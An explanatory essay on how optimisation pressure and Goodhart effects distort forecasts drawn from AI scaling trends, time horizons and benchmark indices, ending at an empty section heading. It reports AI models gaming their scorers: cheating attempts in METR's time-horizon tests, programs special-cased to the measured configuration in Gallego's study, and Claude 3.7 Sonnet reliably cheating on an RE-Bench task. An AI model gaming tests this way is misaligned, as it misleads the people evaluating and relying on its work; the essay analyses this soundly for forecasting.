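# How optimisation pressure affects forecasts drawn from AI scaling trends

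## What scaling forecasts measure and how optimisation can mislead them

Forecasters often predict AI progress by fitting a curve to past performance, plotted against computing power or time, and extending it. This works only if the score still measures what it measured in the old data, which may no longer be true once people, training procedures or the models themselves push the score upward. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about 11.3 hours, if every attempt in which the model cheated counts as a failure. Counting those attempts as successes raises the estimate to more than 270 hours. METR considers neither figure robust.

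The quantity in that example is the model's 50% time horizon. Evaluators estimate that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled human this long. The time horizon is a proxy, meaning a measurable stand-in for the target, which is what the forecaster or designer cares about, such as useful software work. The proxy-target gap is the amount by which the proxy overstates the target, in the same units. Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process selects or trains for a high value of the proxy.

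In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to fail once somebody uses it for control, which is now known as Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts these failures into four kinds. But pressure on a proxy very often improves the target too (students who cram for an exam do learn some of the subject), so forecasters can learn little from the presence of pressure alone. It is more useful to know how much of the measured improvement reflects improvement in the target, and whether that share is changing.

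### From computing power to effects in the world

A scaling law is a fitted formula relating a model's performance to the computing power, data or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) that went into it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of many sizes and recorded their loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text: take the probability that the model gave to the word or word-piece ("token") that actually came next, take minus its logarithm, and average over the text. Lower is better. They found that, for well-chosen model sizes, loss falls as a power of computing power C:

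L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C₀ is a fitted constant. Ten times the computing power therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. That is a modest return, but a remarkably steady one.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, split the loss into parts:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. They fitted this formula to more than 400 models, the largest with just over 16 billion parameters, and concluded that the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher was too big for the amount of compute used to train it. So they used the same amount of compute to train a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on about four times as much data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

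König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that researchers who announce a scaling law are usually claiming that results from small models carry over to large ones, which only larger models can confirm. The claim has held up well for loss, though not perfectly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that the Chinchilla formula's predictions get worse as the gap in computing power between the fitted models and the predicted ones grows. This error comes from extrapolation and doesn't involve gaming.

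The loss laws only relate computing power to training loss, though. A forecast about the world must also relate training loss to test scores, and test scores to effects in the world.

The link between loss and test scores is much less regular. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them (39%). On the others, the score was noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, or changed direction, and on some it got worse as the loss improved. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more optimistic. They argue that forecasting through loss compounds the errors of two fits, so they predict accuracy Q directly from computing power C, using −log Q = A/C^α. Across twelve benchmarks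 (standard tests), this formula predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times the training budget to within about two percentage points on average.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because Krajewski and colleagues kept the training recipe nearly fixed, while Lourie and colleagues compared models from different training texts and experimental set-ups and found that such changes can alter the shape of the curve. A public forecast that pools several companies' models over several years is more like Lourie and colleagues' comparison. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) gives another reason to doubt such a forecast, which is that loss and computing power carry no information about any particular task, so their relation to accuracy on that task can drift during training.

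None of these formulas describes how test scores relate to effects in the world. König and colleagues would treat that as a question of construct validity, meaning whether researchers have measured what they asked about.

### Where the pressure enters

Training a language model is already optimisation against a proxy, since every step adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. But held-out loss, the loss on text that the model did not train on, is harder to game than a task score. To lower it, the model has to give higher probability to the tokens that actually come next throughout the held-out text (Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million tokens). Probabilities must sum to one, so the model can't give every possible token a high probability. It does best on average by giving the true probabilities, and even then its average loss can't fall below E. A task score may rest on a few hundred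 questions, where a model can gain by guessing the answer format, or on a script that runs some tests and counts any output that passes them.

Held-out loss can also mislead, partly because it depends on which text is held out. Lourie and colleagues show a case where swapping ordinary web text for computer code reverses which of two training collections looks better for a question-answering task. Loss also falls if the held-out text leaks into the training data, even if the model is no better at predicting new text. Forecasting loss instead of task scores doesn't solve the problem, because few forecasters are interested in next-token prediction itself. Loss is harder to improve artificially than task scores, but it is a less direct measure of what they want to forecast.

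Optimisation pressure affects the relationship between loss and test scores in several ways, most directly when developers train on the proxy. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by visitors' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test drawn from the same kind of prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The added data had limited benefit on other tasks.

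Developers also choose data and methods by test results, a milder and far more common practice. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), from researchers at Apple, does this explicitly by ranking web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and training on the top of the ranking. In experiments with more than 500 models, a strong existing filter needed 2.1 times the computing power to match the method's results on those benchmarks, though the method somewhat weakened broader abilities. König and colleagues cite a range of evidence that newer models' training data increasingly reflect benchmark tasks. If so, forecasters who fit a curve through several generations of models will credit better architecture with gains that partly came from better-matched data.

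Best-of-n selection means drawing n outputs and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. A developer can do the same with whole models by testing many variants and publishing only the best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. They also submitted one of their own models twice under different names and got scores of 1052 and 1069. The error ranges overlap, so the difference is noise, but a developer who may keep the higher score benefits from it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) gives the expected inflation as the standard deviation of the noise times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. For n = 27 that maximum is about 2.0, so the best of 27 equally good variants should score about two standard deviations of the noise too high.

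Test scores most visibly fail to predict real-world effects when a model exploits its scorer. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three frontier models write and rewrite programs for graphics chips, while a simple loop kept each new version that scored better on a set of measured configurations. Gallego then ran the winners on a configuration the loop had never used, and 16 of the 53 wins (30%) did not carry over. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 had written a fast path for d = 2, the only case the loop measured. The program became 8.14 times faster there, but on the held-out case, d = 3, it ran slower than the version it started from. Nobody had prompted the models to game anything, and the task descriptions asked for general-purpose code. The result shows that selection on a score can be enough to produce programs that exploit the scorer. However, this is a single-author preprint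 about one rather specialised kind of program, so the 30% rate can't be assumed to hold elsewhere.

### Score, target and gap

One identity covers all of these cases. Write S for the score, T for the target in the same units, and G for the gap:

S = T + G

This is true by definition, since G is whatever is left over. The slope of the score is therefore the slope of the target plus the slope of the gap.

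Suppose a score rises from 40 to 60 from one generation of models to the next, while the gap rises from 5 to 13. The target went from 35 to 47. It rose 12 points and not 20, and the other 8 points (40% of the apparent trend) were gap. Here is the same score carried one generation further, with a gap that stays at 5 and with a gap that keeps growing by 8:

| Generation | Score | Target if the gap stays at 5 | Target if the gap grows by 8 each time |
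|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 35 | 35 |
| 2 | 60 | 55 | 47 |
| 3 (extrapolated) | 80 | 75 | 59 |

If the gap between the score and the target is constant, the forecast has the right slope but the wrong level, and one accurate check against the target, at any date, is enough to correct it. A changing gap makes the slope wrong, which a single check can't fix. Suppose a forecaster audits generation 2, finds a gap of 13 points, and subtracts 13 from every later score. The forecast for generation 3 will be 67, when the target is 59, and the error will grow by 8 points with each later generation.

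The identity involves addition, so it makes sense to apply it to the logarithms of time horizons, which have grown roughly by doubling. A constant gap on this scale is a constant ratio between measured and true horizons. If measured horizons were twice the true ones at every date, the doubling time would still be correct, but true horizons would reach any threshold one doubling time later than forecast. If instead measured horizons double every 4 months and the factor of overstatement doubles every 12 months, true horizons double every 6 months (1/4 − 1/12 = 1/6), and the forecast gets steadily worse.

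Some gaps stay roughly constant. Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on kinds of text that differed from the training text, and the loss was higher by a nearly fixed amount as the models improved. Publishing the best of 27 variants every year would also add a roughly constant bonus to the score, if the noise stayed the same. But moving from 3 variants to 27 would raise the expected bonus from about 0.85 standard deviations to about 2, and that increase would look like progress. Gaps can also open abruptly. In the three searches that Gallego traces round by round, measured and held-out performance behave similarly until a shortcut enters the program. After that, the measured score keeps rising while held-out performance drops below its starting point or the output fails outright.

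In practice, forecasters observe S but seldom T. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts results from many benchmarks on a common scale, separates benchmarks on which frontier companies have publicly reported a score from those on which they have not. But a common scale needs an anchor benchmark, and the two groups cannot share one because they have no benchmarks in common, so the comparison could not directly measure the effect of optimisation pressure.

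Experimenters get round this by creating their own target. The proxy is often a reward model, which is trained to predict which outputs people prefer, and its predictions are the score to optimise. The experimenters choose a different score, called the gold reward, treat it as the true target, and do not use it in the optimisation. They can then plot both scores against the amount of optimisation pressure, given as n in best-of-n or as the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised model's output distribution has moved from its starting distribution.

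### Gaming, leakage, ceilings and noise

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring rule instead of doing the intended task. The d = 2 shortcut is a mild case, since the program still gave correct answers for d = 3. In two of Gallego's other failures, the winning program gave wrong answers on the held-out configuration.

Contamination means that test items are in the training data, so the model may remember the answers even if the scoring rule is sound. Fresh questions expose contamination, but they won't expose reward hacking if the same faulty scorer grades them. Matching training data to a benchmark is less clear-cut. The Apple researchers used only the benchmarks' practice questions as a guide and removed text that overlapped with the test questions, and scores still rose.

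Saturation happens when a score is so close to its maximum that it can rise little further. The curve flattens while the target may keep rising, so a forecaster who extends the flat part will underestimate the target. Gallego found two failures of roughly this type among the sixteen. In one, a real 1.40-fold speed-up shrank to 1.01-fold on the held-out size because memory bandwidth already limited both the old and new programs.

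Ordinary measurement error raises scores about as often as it lowers them, so it averages out with more data unless someone selects on it. More data doesn't help when a test measures the wrong thing, which is why König and colleagues distinguish statistical validity from construct validity.

Some gains made under optimisation pressure carry over to tests that were not the target. Of Gallego's 53 wins, 37 carried over, including speed-ups of 4.8 to 27 times on a held-out case that used different arithmetic from the measured ones, although a few of the 37 succeeded because the task description gave away the held-out configuration. When the Apple researchers aimed their data selection at 39 other benchmarks, the resulting models still matched or beat models trained with the usual filter on the untargeted tests. That result is hard to explain unless the pressure had improved the models' general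 ability.

A flawed scorer can also understate the target. Krajewski and colleagues note that several popular benchmarks contain mislabelled or ambiguous questions, which cap the score below 100%. If a tenth of the answer key is wrong, a model that answers half the questions correctly scores about 45, and one that answers them all correctly scores 90. The target rises 50 points between the two models but the score rises only 45, so the gap is negative and growing, and the trend is too shallow. A score well above 90 would be grounds for suspecting contamination, since the easiest way to reach it is to have memorised the key's mistakes.

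## What published forecasts assume about optimisation

A forecaster who extrapolates a score to predict a different target can estimate the gap between them in the forecasting model, mention it in the text as a reason for caution, or leave it out. Published forecasts take all three approaches, mostly depending on what they predict. Formulas for loss and test accuracy have no term for the gap. Forecasts of when a real-world event will happen, such as when an AI system will be able to replace a company's programmers, include numerical estimates of the gap, but these are largely guesses.

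### Formulas for loss and accuracy

Kaplan et al. and Hoffmann et al. did not need such a term because they set out to predict the loss itself. König et al. cite a case in which developers accurately predicted a 67-billion-parameter model's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. They also cite several findings that scaling laws hold only while the mix of training text stays the same.

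Forecasts of ability based on loss can be unreliable. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* compares 18 reasoning models on six hard benchmarks. Ranking the models by their loss on ordinary web text gave an average correlation of only 0.36 with their ranking by accuracy, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Ranking them by how they predicted the steps of worked solutions, with weights learned on other benchmarks, raised the correlation to 0.81.

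Forecasting accuracy directly has its own difficulty, which is that small models score near zero on hard tests, and a row of zeros has no slope to extend. To get round this, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, gave the models hints. One method shows the model the first part of a correct solution, another shows the whole solution with some of the words hidden, and a third lets a stronger model influence each choice of token. At a hint level H of zero, the test is the original one. Accuracy rose smoothly with H, and extra help acted much like extra size, so they fitted a single formula to both:

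accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, C is the logarithm of computing power or of the number of parameters, and the other symbols are fitted constants, including F, the floor for the weakest models. The forecaster fits this equation to small models at every hint level, then sets the hint level H to zero and C to the scale of the large model.

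On one family of models, a formula fitted to models trained with at most 10²⁰ arithmetic operations predicted the score of a model trained with 10²³ to within 3 points. The larger model scored 25.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A standard law was off by 13 points, and by 12 when fitted to models trained with up to 10²² operations. Across the families and benchmarks tested, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. This is a large improvement, although the main comparisons leave out cases where every model in the family already scored above zero, and so concentrate on cases where a standard law has the least information to use.

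The improvement is in forecasting the test score, though. If one developer trained a whole family of models on text resembling the test, the forecast will include any score inflation that the small and large models share. Van Adrichem and colleagues also point out that reliable accuracy laws would let developers optimise design decisions directly for particular tasks. A developer who can predict with little compute how each candidate training mix will score at full size can pick the best-scoring one. That puts more optimisation pressure on the test than picking by loss would, so better forecasts of the score could make it a worse guide to anything else.

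### One scale for many benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI (a research organisation that tracks AI trends) and Google DeepMind, gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α:

score = σ(α(C − D))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The researchers fitted this relationship to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The best models' capability rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), and 0.55 units is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They extended the linear trend to October 2028 and used the relation between their index and METR's published time horizons to convert the result into a horizon of 17 weeks.

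Nobody trains a model on the index, but developers do optimise for the tests that go into it. If a developer optimises for one kind of test, its models' scores will differ from what the formula predicts. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse than predicted on a benchmark that involves images. The researchers took this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code.

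Optimisation pressure on all the tests at once would not show up in the misfits. Suppose it raises every score by as much as g extra units of capability would. Each score becomes σ(α(C + g − D)), so the fit returns C + g as the model's capability and the misfits don't change. If g grows by 0.1 units a year, only 0.45 of the estimated 0.55 units of yearly capability growth is real, and by the researchers' own conversion, the time horizon doubles about every five months rather than every four.

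The same ambiguity affects their search for accelerations. They found that the rate of progress nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Their procedure also detected accelerations in an average of 38% of simulated series that had none, so they recommend using it only to prompt further investigation. But even a real break in the index could come from faster growth in either ability or the gap.

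The researchers warn in their discussion of limitations that benchmarks often lack realism, cover only part of economically useful work and lean towards mathematics and reasoning. They add that scores depend on test conditions, which often differ from those in real use. They suggest giving more weight to benchmarks one trusts, but their forecast for 2028 includes no numerical adjustment for any of these problems.

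### Adding time for what the benchmark leaves out

The forecasts behind AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025, deal most explicitly with the gap between performance on tests and performance at real work. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) tried to predict when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. Both of their forecasting methods have parameters for this gap.

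The simpler method extends METR's time horizons. Lifland thought that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six months on real work, but about ten years on an extended version of METR's tasks, which is twenty times as long. Twenty times is about 4.3 doublings, or 19 months at the 4.5-month doubling time they took as their central estimate. His 80% interval for the required horizon on METR's tasks ran from one month to 1,200 years, so the correction is very uncertain. (METR's readings have since become uncertain too, since they depend heavily on how one counts attempts where the model cheated.)

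In the other method, which they call benchmarks-and-gaps, they first forecast when models would reach a score of 1.5 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. They put that score at roughly the level of the best humans, and their fitted curve reached it in 2026. Then they listed what a model with that score would still lack, and estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, each missing ability would take. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied its own estimates. The medians, in months, were:

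| What the model still has to manage | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without tests or other feedback supplied | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Low cost and high speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything not listed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

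The row about feedback is the most relevant to optimisation pressure. RE-Bench tasks have objective scoring functions, which make best-of-n selection possible, while real projects often have only vaguely described deliverables. Lifland and Jurkovic based their estimate for this row on how much worse models do on RE-Bench without that selection. They also removed two of the benchmark's seven tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on one, and METR could not get it to attempt the task honestly. The other was easy enough to get right by luck that best-of-n selection would have distorted the score.

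These parameters strongly affect the forecast. FutureSearch used the same method in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* and got a median of January 2032, or November 2033 after allowing for factors outside the model. Lifland's median from the same method in April 2025 was 2028. He and FutureSearch used the same probability distribution for the date at which models would reach 1.5 on RE-Bench, so the four-year difference must come from their assumptions about what happens afterwards.

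*Comments on AI 2027* addresses the objection that people are bad at judging which abilities a job requires, so forecasters who use this method keep discovering new gaps once models have crossed the old ones. It replies that with earlier benchmarks, it was usually clearer in advance that solving them would leave models nowhere near superhuman coding. The last row of the table also partly answers the objection, although FutureSearch's figure for that row is almost five times Jurkovic's.

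Lifland and Jurkovic used what they knew of models in early 2025 to estimate how far a model would still have to go after scoring 1.5 on RE-Bench. If developers later train heavily on similar tasks, models could reach that score sooner but with further still to go. The method allows only for a gap of a given size at saturation, so the estimates in the later rows of the table would then be too small.

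### Measures closer to the work

In August 2026, the group behind AI 2027 added two measures to its model. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) explains that nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to its new milestone, an AI good enough that a company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters therefore also extrapolate the leading AI company's revenue and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

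AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, put uplift at 2 today and at 20 when the milestone arrives, and assumed that uplift minus one doubles every five months. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. An uplift figure should already include some of the losses from misbehaving models, since an engineer who has to redo a model's work has saved little time. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, similarly argues that problems with models' alignment and judgement have already held uplift down and so should be part of the trend. He adds that the trend could slow if those problems take longer to fix than the technical ones.

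Uplift is hard to measure. Surveys of Anthropic's employees gave estimates of 1.25 and, seven months later, 4. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo accepts that the employees probably overestimate uplift, but argues that this has little effect on the growth rate unless the bias has been increasing significantly.

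That is correct if the bias multiplies uplift minus one by the same factor in each survey. Suppose employees always report twice the true value of uplift minus one. The true uplifts are then 1.125 and 2.5, so uplift minus one still grew twelvefold, although the milestone is one doubling further away. If employees were accurate in the first survey and reported twice the true value only in the later one, true growth was sixfold, and the doubling time rises from about 2 months to 2.7. Kokotajlo assumed a doubling time of five months, which is more cautious than either, partly because he deferred to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

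Companies optimise revenue. A customer's payment is some evidence that the product was useful, but the forecasters acknowledge that revenue also depends on margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to serving customers. They found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the continually updated version of the Rosetta Stone scale, so any inflation in that index also affects this forecast.

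Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from extrapolating trends in time horizons, uplift and revenue, and he took this as a reason for somewhat more confidence. It is a fairly weak reason because he chose the parameters for all three himself, and the forecasters concede that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing.

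### Expert judgement and a review of the field

In surveys, experts estimate the dates or probabilities of the events themselves, and no developer trains a model to shift those estimates. But the experts have seen the same benchmark scores as everyone else, and each has discounted them by an amount the survey doesn't record.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed such surveys for RAND, an American research organisation, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. In one of them, the Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly questions a panel of experts. In 2025, the median panel member expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems (famous open problems in mathematics) by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%. A proof is either correct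 or not, which leaves little room for gaming, so the experts must disagree about something other than gaming. The wording of the question matters even more. In a separate 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. That 69-year difference is much larger than the corrections in the AI 2027 forecasts.

On benchmarks, Sarma and colleagues are blunt. They call the core problem a variant of Goodhart's law and describe saturation, gaming and doubtful validity as its forms. They list it as a significant risk for anyone extrapolating trends, and expect it to undermine any fixed test in the end. However, they use it to decide how far to trust a forecast and not to change the forecast's date. They rate growth in computing power as a highly robust signal, the continuation of scaling laws as medium, and specific timeline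 predictions as low. When they note that many leading models have bunched together in the high 80s on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they leave open whether the models really have similar abilities or developers have optimised for a common target. (Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, with human researchers directing, checking and revising it, so it's best used as a map of the literature.)

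Sarma and colleagues also rate the shift towards earlier dates highly, because surveys, prediction markets and computing-power models have all moved the same way. But if the forecasters are all reacting to the same benchmark scores, inflated scores would move their forecasts together. Sarma and colleagues do warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors, and that claims about AI's contribution to AI research come largely from employees with a motive to emphasise it.

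The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What forecasters extend | Who pushes on it | How the gap enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss laws | Loss on held-out text | The training process | No term; loss is the thing forecast |
| Accuracy laws, with or without hints | Accuracy on a named test | Developers who choose data and methods by test results | No term in the formula |
| Capability index | Capability fitted to many benchmarks | Developers, through the separate tests | Written caveat |
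| Time-horizon extension | Horizon on METR's tasks | Developers who train models for long tasks | Parameter: a longer horizon required on the test than at work |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps | RE-Bench score, then months of further progress | Developers, and models that cheat | Parameters, in months |
| Uplift and revenue | Reported speed-up; company income | Companies seeking customers and investment | Judgement when choosing parameters |
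| Expert surveys | Respondents' beliefs | Nobody directly | Unstated, inside each answer |

### What better statistics can repair

Some failures of these methods have nothing to do with optimisation. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies on the ten tasks they shared, and show three on which the trends differed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study's models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range. The other study's models covered a wider range and did show a trend. More data solved that problem, just as hints solve the problem of small models that score zero. Lourie and colleagues say that accuracy laws are unreliable under current practice but may improve with better techniques.

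Their other examples are less tidy. On a test of common sense, accuracy improved cleanly in one study but changed direction in the other, where the questions had fewer answer choices. The two groups were giving slightly different tests, and nobody had gamed either one. A forecaster who knows about such a change can treat the results as separate series. Optimisation is harder to handle because the way models reach a high score can change while the questions and scoring stay exactly the same.

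*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) extends Goodhart's law, arguing that the score on an optimised benchmark increasingly measures the optimisation process. A fixed benchmark is a sample from a fixed distribution of problems, so a high score cannot prove that a model will do well on a different distribution. The logic is sound, but a forecaster can't use it to estimate how quickly the score becomes a worse measure of ability. A model may also do well on new problems even if its benchmark score couldn't prove that it would.

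More precise fitting doesn't help here. In the previous section's worked example, the score reached 80 in the third generation while the target reached 59. A forecast that missed the score by 4.3 points, the median error with hints, would be an excellent forecast of the score. But even if that forecast was too low, it would overstate the target by more than 16 points.

Forecasters cannot separate the effect of better model design from that of better-matched training data just by analysing published scores more cleverly. König and colleagues explain that this requires experiments or outside knowledge of how the developers produced the models, because scores alone are not enough to test the assumption that nothing else changed alongside the design.

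### Forecasts that were too low

Past forecasts give several reasons not to lower every forecast a little to allow for gaming. Between 2021 and 2023, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked predictions of benchmark scores. As Sarma and colleagues recount, both AI experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on general forecasting questions) consistently predicted scores that were too low on tests such as MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The actual scores were far into the upper tail of their forecasts. Steinhardt's own predictions and those of the crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website, were the best calibrated. In the second year the AI experts' predictions improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

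The Rosetta Stone paper reports a milder case from a test of its own method. A straight line through the data up to September 2024 slightly underestimated progress over the following year, probably because companies adopted reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The paper deliberately used the least favourable starting date. Still, a forecaster who had lowered that line to allow for gaming would have been less accurate.

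However, these were all forecasts of scores. Someone predicting a published score does not need to subtract the gap between score and ability, since that inflation is part of what they are predicting. A growing gap would also help explain why scores kept beating expectations. The record is therefore good evidence against lowering forecasts of scores, but much weaker evidence about forecasts of ability or economic effect.

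Forecasts of artificial general intelligence have little track record. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which compared the computing power available for AI with estimates for the human brain, had a median of about 2050, and analyses with updated trends now give about 2030. Between 2020 and early 2026, the Metaculus median moved from about 2070 to about 2033. These revisions are large, but they are changes of opinion rather than outcomes, and the people who made them had been watching the same benchmark scores rise.

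By contrast, the AI 2027 forecasters judge in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* that reality has moved at about 70 to 90% of their scenario's pace. Uplift lagged well behind the other measures, partly because they have since lowered their estimate of its starting level. In 2025, Lifland's model gave December 2028, but he forecast 2030 to allow for problems he hadn't thought of. He now thinks 2030 looks closer to the truth, although nobody can confirm this until the milestone is reached.

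A forecast can underestimate both the trend in scores and the gap between the score and the target, and these errors partly cancel. Suppose a forecaster expects a score of 60 and uses that number as the forecast for the target. The actual score is 75, but 8 of those points are gap, so the target is 67 and the forecast was 7 points too low. If the forecaster had correctly subtracted 8 points for the gap but kept the same trend, the forecast would have been 52, which is 15 points too low.

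## Theory of what happens when a proxy is optimised

A forecaster who models the gap between proxy and target has to assume how that gap changes. It might stay constant, grow steadily or open suddenly, and the target might level off or even fall while the proxy score keeps rising. Theorists have described mechanisms that produce each of these patterns, mostly for idealised optimisers.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

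The four kinds of Goodhart effect that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish have different causes, and they bend trend lines differently.

Regressional effects come from noise, because selecting the highest scores also selects for luck. This happens, for example, when a company publishes only the best of many variants. The trend line then sits too high, but its slope is wrong only if the noise or the number of variants changes. This effect occurs with every inexact measure, which is why Manheim and Garrabrant call it the most fundamental of the four.

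Extremal effects appear when optimisation pushes the proxy outside the range where anyone has checked it. For example, the Rosetta Stone researchers converted their capability index into a 17-week time horizon using a relation fitted to models with horizons of at most a few hours. Such a relation may only approximate a curve locally, or the underlying process may change beyond some point. In either case, the trend fits the old data and then bends up or down beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low when the wind exceeds their design limit, which would lead people to underestimate a storm.

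Causal effects arise when someone intervenes on the proxy, or on something that influences it, in a way that weakens its relationship to the target. If a teacher drills pupils in general test technique, their marks on two different tests may both rise, but the marks will probably agree less well than before. Developers do something similar when they choose training text that resembles benchmark questions. When they adopt this method, the benchmark score jumps but the target rises by less, so a trend line drawn through the jump is too steep.

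Adversarial effects require another party with different goals, such as a company that wants a high ranking. Old data can be especially misleading about these effects. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the regulator's measure is the regulator's goal plus a factor X, while the agent selects on a measure equal to its own goal multiplied by X. If X is normally distributed around zero, the agent's measure and goal are uncorrelated across all cases. They become correlated only among the cases the regulator selects, so unselected data would not reveal the problem. A gap between a score and what it is meant to measure can likewise stay near zero for years, then open when the score starts to affect sales or funding, which looks like faster progress on a chart.

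### Selecting on noise

The regressional case is simple enough to work out exactly. Let T be a model's target value and N the noise in its score, both normal with mean zero and independent of each other, and let the score be S = T + N. When two quantities are jointly normal, the best estimate of one given the other is a straight line, with a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of the known quantity. The covariance of T and S is just Var(T), because the noise is unrelated to T. So the expected target at a score of x is:

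E[T | S = x] = x · Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(N))

This fraction, r, is one half if the variances are equal. A model that scores 4 then has an expected target value of 2, and the other 2 points are expected to come from luck.

Now suppose the best scores in four successive generations are 2, 4, 6 and 8:

| Best score | Expected target if r stays at 0.5 | Expected target if r falls from 0.5 to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
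| 2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 4 | 1.6 |

A fixed r halves the slope but leaves the line straight, so a forecaster who had measured r once could keep using that value. If r falls, the line bends, and in the last generation the expected target drops even though the score rises as fast as before.

The ratio r can fall because the noise grows, for example when long tasks are so expensive that evaluators can afford only a few. It can also fall because the real differences between models shrink. If Var(T) falls to a quarter of its old value while the noise stays the same, r drops from 1/2 to 1/5. Shrinking differences are a concern for tests like MMLU, where many leading models have similar scores. But r rises when evaluators add questions or repeat their runs, and a forecaster who keeps using the old ratio will then underestimate progress.

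The formula applies only to deviations from the average, but much of a long-run trend is movement in the average itself. If the average score is m, the expected target is m + r(x − m). Suppose the average rises from 40 to 60 and the leading model is always 8 points ahead. With r at one half, the leader's score goes from 48 to 68 and its expected target from 44 to 64. Both rise by 20, so the score trend has the right slope. If the lead instead doubles to 16 points over the same period, perhaps because the company tried more variants, the score rises by 28 and the expected target by 24. Noise can therefore explain much of one model's lead on a leaderboard, but usually a much smaller share of several years of progress.

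In decision analysis, James Smith and Robert Winkler (2006) called this effect the optimiser's curse. If someone estimates the value of several options, with each estimate correct on average, and picks the option with the highest estimate, that option will on average be worth less than its estimate. This is because the highest estimate is on average at least as high as the value of the truly best option, and the chosen option can't be worth more than that.

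Selection is still useful despite the curse. Suppose a company tests 27 variants, and true quality and noise each have a variance of 1. The best score will average about 2.8, of which 1.4 is quality and 1.4 is luck. With only 3 variants, the best score averages 1.2, again split equally. Trying more variants therefore gives the company a better model but also a more inflated score. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards its prior expectation. If quality and noise are normally distributed, this means multiplying the estimate's deviation from that expectation by r. The correction removes the disappointment on average, but only if the forecaster has the right value of r.

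### When a few errors are enormous

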